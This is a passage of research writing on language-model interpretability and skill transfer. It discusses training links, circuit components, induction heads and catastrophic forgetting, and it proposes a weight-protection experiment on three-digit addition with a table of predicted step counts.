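A training link is the better guide to how new data will affect a model, because it comes from training on that data. It gives no information about where the model stores what it learns. Finding a component helps with changing a finished model, as with the repaired colour circuit, but it doesn't show which data would strengthen that component.

Components can still help to plan training. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on QNLI, then on news topics and then on film reviews, its QNLI accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. Accuracy was 86.5% when they let each new task change only its own small set of parameters, excluding any that belonged to earlier tasks, and reset the parameters of later tasks when testing an earlier one. Liu and colleagues used internal activations to predict learning curves, but similar activations don't establish that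 two tasks depend on the same component.

Induction heads form during a short period of training, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in one set of models, and during the same period the models get much better at using earlier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating these heads in a finished model shows only that the model needs them at that stage. To show that forming the heads caused the improvement, researchers have to intervene on their formation.

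Showing that a model needs a head does not show what the head does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads that a model needed for a task and that often contained readable information about it. Moving their activations to a different prompt had no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or did no better than a control. A head that a model needs for a task may therefore not be a reusable skill.

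### An experiment that would join the two definitions

Three-digit addition would suit a joint experiment because the link from the tens digit to the ones digit could plausibly come from a component of the model, the part that adds the ones column.

1. Train a copy of a model on an equal mixture of ones-digit and tens-digit examples. Use patching to look for the part that adds the ones column, and check that ablating it harms both slices much more than ablating random parts of the same size does.
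2. Go back to the starting model and repeat the run with the same examples in the same order. This time, prevent the tens-digit examples from changing that part's weights, but let the ones-digit examples change them as usual.
3. Repeat the run again, protecting a random set of weights of the same size instead.
4. In each run, count the steps needed to reach a loss of 0.01 on the ones digit.

Ablating the part throughout training would be a less precise test, because computing the ones digit also depends on that part. A model trained only on ones-digit examples would also do worse, so it would be hard to distinguish a missing link from a general loss of ability.

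Suppose a model trained only on ones-digit examples needs 1,000 steps. The original experiment found that the mixture reduced the number of steps by 32%, which would mean 680 steps here. If the tens-digit examples didn't help, the mixture would need about 2,000 steps, because only half of its examples are for the ones digit. The table lists the expected results under two explanations.

| Training run | If the shared part accounts for the link | If it plays no role in the link |
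|---|---|---|
| Ones digit alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mixture | 680 | 680 |
| Mixture, shared part protected from tens-digit examples | Over 1,000 | About 680 |
| Mixture, random weights protected | About 680 | About 680 |

If the result is above 1,000 steps, the edge no longer exists under Chen and colleagues' definition. A result between 680 and 1,000 would mean the part accounts for some of the benefit.

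The hardest problem is that the part may not exist at the start of training. If the researcher protects the weights where it formed last time, it might form somewhere else, so a result of about 680 steps would not rule out a shared component. Starting from a checkpoint where the part has begun to form would reduce this risk, and so would repeating the search for it after each run. With AdamW, the researcher would also need to remove the tens-digit gradients for the protected weights before the optimiser adds them to its running averages, because otherwise those gradients would still affect later steps.

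LEGO could test whether shared components predict links more generally, because it has an edge from skill 2 to skill 4 but none from skill 3 to skill 4. If sharing explains the difference, skill 4 should have more components in common with skill 2 than with skill 3, and preventing training on skill 2 examples from changing those components should remove the benefit to skill 4. If skill 4 shares just as many components with skill 3, the amount of sharing can't determine whether one skill helps a model learn another.
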